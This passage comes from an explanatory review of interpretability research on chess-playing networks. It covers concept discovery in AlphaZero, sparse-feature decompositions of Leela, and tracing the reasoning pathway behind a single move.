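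One concept shows how hard it is to say what the players learned. In its first puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to e3, a good square. AlphaZero first attacked from g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The pawn advance weakened Black's king, and in one line White could give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn advance in front of its own king. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that both plans improve the placement of pieces while exploiting the opponent's weaknesses, but admit it isn't clear exactly what the positions have in common.

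They tried to clarify such concepts by linking them to known ones that tend to appear in the same positions. This concept was linked to space and recapturing pieces. But the full network contained 29% of all possible links, so a link to a familiar concept only slightly narrows down the meaning.

### Sparse features

A sparse autoencoder looks for many more patterns than matrix factorisation does, but uses only a few of them at a time. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations $x$ from a long list of features:

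$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Each feature has a fixed direction $d_i$ and a strength $f_i(x)$, which is zero for nearly every feature on any given input. The term $b$ is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the number of active features low. This is meant to make each feature correspond to one recognisable thing, since no feature has to serve several purposes.

Board games were an early testing ground because researchers can check a feature against the actual board. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports tests on chess and Othello networks, in a layer from which researchers could already recover many properties of the board with linear probes. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the approach of Schut and colleagues to Leela, using features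 that distinguish better lines of play from worse ones. According to *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025), the early Othello studies did not compare sparse features with probes across layers.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, went further and decomposed the calculations as well as the activations. They studied a Leela network with 15 layers and 1,024 activations per square. For both the attention step and the feed-forward step in each layer, they trained a sparse replacement that approximates the step's output using 16,384 features, of which only 30 are active on any square. The replacements have 491,520 features in total. Each reproduces more than 60% of the variation in the original output, so some may leave more than a third unexplained.

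Three chess players rated samples of the features for consistency, meaning whether a feature responded to the same kind of thing each time. On a scale of 1 to 5, feed-forward features averaged 4.15 and attention features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's individual neurons. Lin and colleagues also wrote rules for 21 features and checked them automatically. One feature was active on the opponent's knights, with perfect precision and recall. Another seemed to mark squares where the opponent's queen threatened immediate checkmate. Its precision was 67%, but its recall was 10%, so it was inactive for most such threats. The researchers suspect that the network divides these threats among several narrower features.

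### Tracing one move through Leela

To explain a particular move, Lin and colleagues remove each active feature in turn and measure how the move's probability changes. They keep the most influential features and connect two of them if removing the earlier one substantially changes the later one. They call the connected features a reasoning pathway.

In their main example, White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gives this move only 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gives to a pawn capture on g7. The checkmate works because a white bishop protects the queen on h7 and Black's rook doesn't defend that square. The pathway contains features for both facts, and the researchers tested them separately:

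- Blocking the information about the bishop in three attention features lowered the probability of checkmate to 23.4%.
- Copying a feature for "defended by the opponent's rook" onto h7 lowered it to 9.3%.
- Removing a feature that detects White's own pawn on g2 raised it to 90.6%.

The last result is the most informative because the researchers could compare it with a change to the board. When they removed the g2 pawn and left the activations alone, the probability rose to 91.7%, almost the same figure. The feature evidently carries the information about that pawn that matters here. Lin and colleagues add that the pawn makes the network too confident in its defences and less alert to a quick win. That explanation resembles the caution behind Leela's forgotten puzzles, but the experiments on this one position support it less directly.

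They also compared the pathways for the network's top two moves across many positions. The overlap between the two pathways, measured as the number of features in both divided by the number in either, averaged about 7%. Two pathways of 100 features each would have that overlap if they shared 13. The overlap was 1.6% when the network strongly preferred one move and 8.4% when the two were close. When it strongly preferred one move, removing a feature changed later features in the same pathway by an average of 67.1%, but changed those in the rival pathway by only 1.8%. Leela's network therefore seems to process competing moves largely in parallel.

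### Looking for abilities nobody expected

Lin and colleagues argue that their method can identify features that match no existing human concept. None of the 21 features they verified is a clear example, since all can be described in ordinary chess terms, such as checks, captures and the squares a bishop can reach. This is partly because the checking procedure requires a written rule for each feature, and nobody can write a rule for a feature they don't understand. An unfamiliar feature is likely to be classed as uninterpretable, along with features that exist only because the replacement layers are inaccurate.

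The number of candidates makes this worse. If an expert spent five minutes on each, AlphaZero's 720 factors would take 60 hours and Leela's 491,520 features about 41,000 hours, or 20 working years. Lin and colleagues report that language models could not yet interpret the features reliably. Schut and colleagues avoid much of the problem by using a student network to discard most candidates before any person looks at them. Their filter tests whether a concept improves play, which a program can measure without anyone interpreting the concept. The same filter would be a sensible first step for sparse features too.

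However, both methods depend on what the agent already does. Schut and colleagues start from lines that the search rates best, and a reasoning pathway starts from a move to which the network gives some probability. Neither would easily find an ability that doesn't yet affect the agent's choices. Matrix factorisation and the sparse features themselves don't have this restriction, but they don't show which patterns deserve attention.

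None of these studies followed discovered concepts through training. McGrath and colleagues factorised only the fully trained network, and Lin and colleagues decomposed one finished network. Schut and colleagues used earlier checkpoints to select positions and to serve as students, but extracted the concepts from the final network. Once a concept has been found, its example positions could provide labels for ordinary probes at every earlier checkpoint, which would show in hindsight when the concept appeared. Detecting a concept as it emerges would require running the discovery method during training. Features fitted separately at two checkpoints come in no common order, so researchers would have to match them before they could tell a new feature from an old one that had changed.
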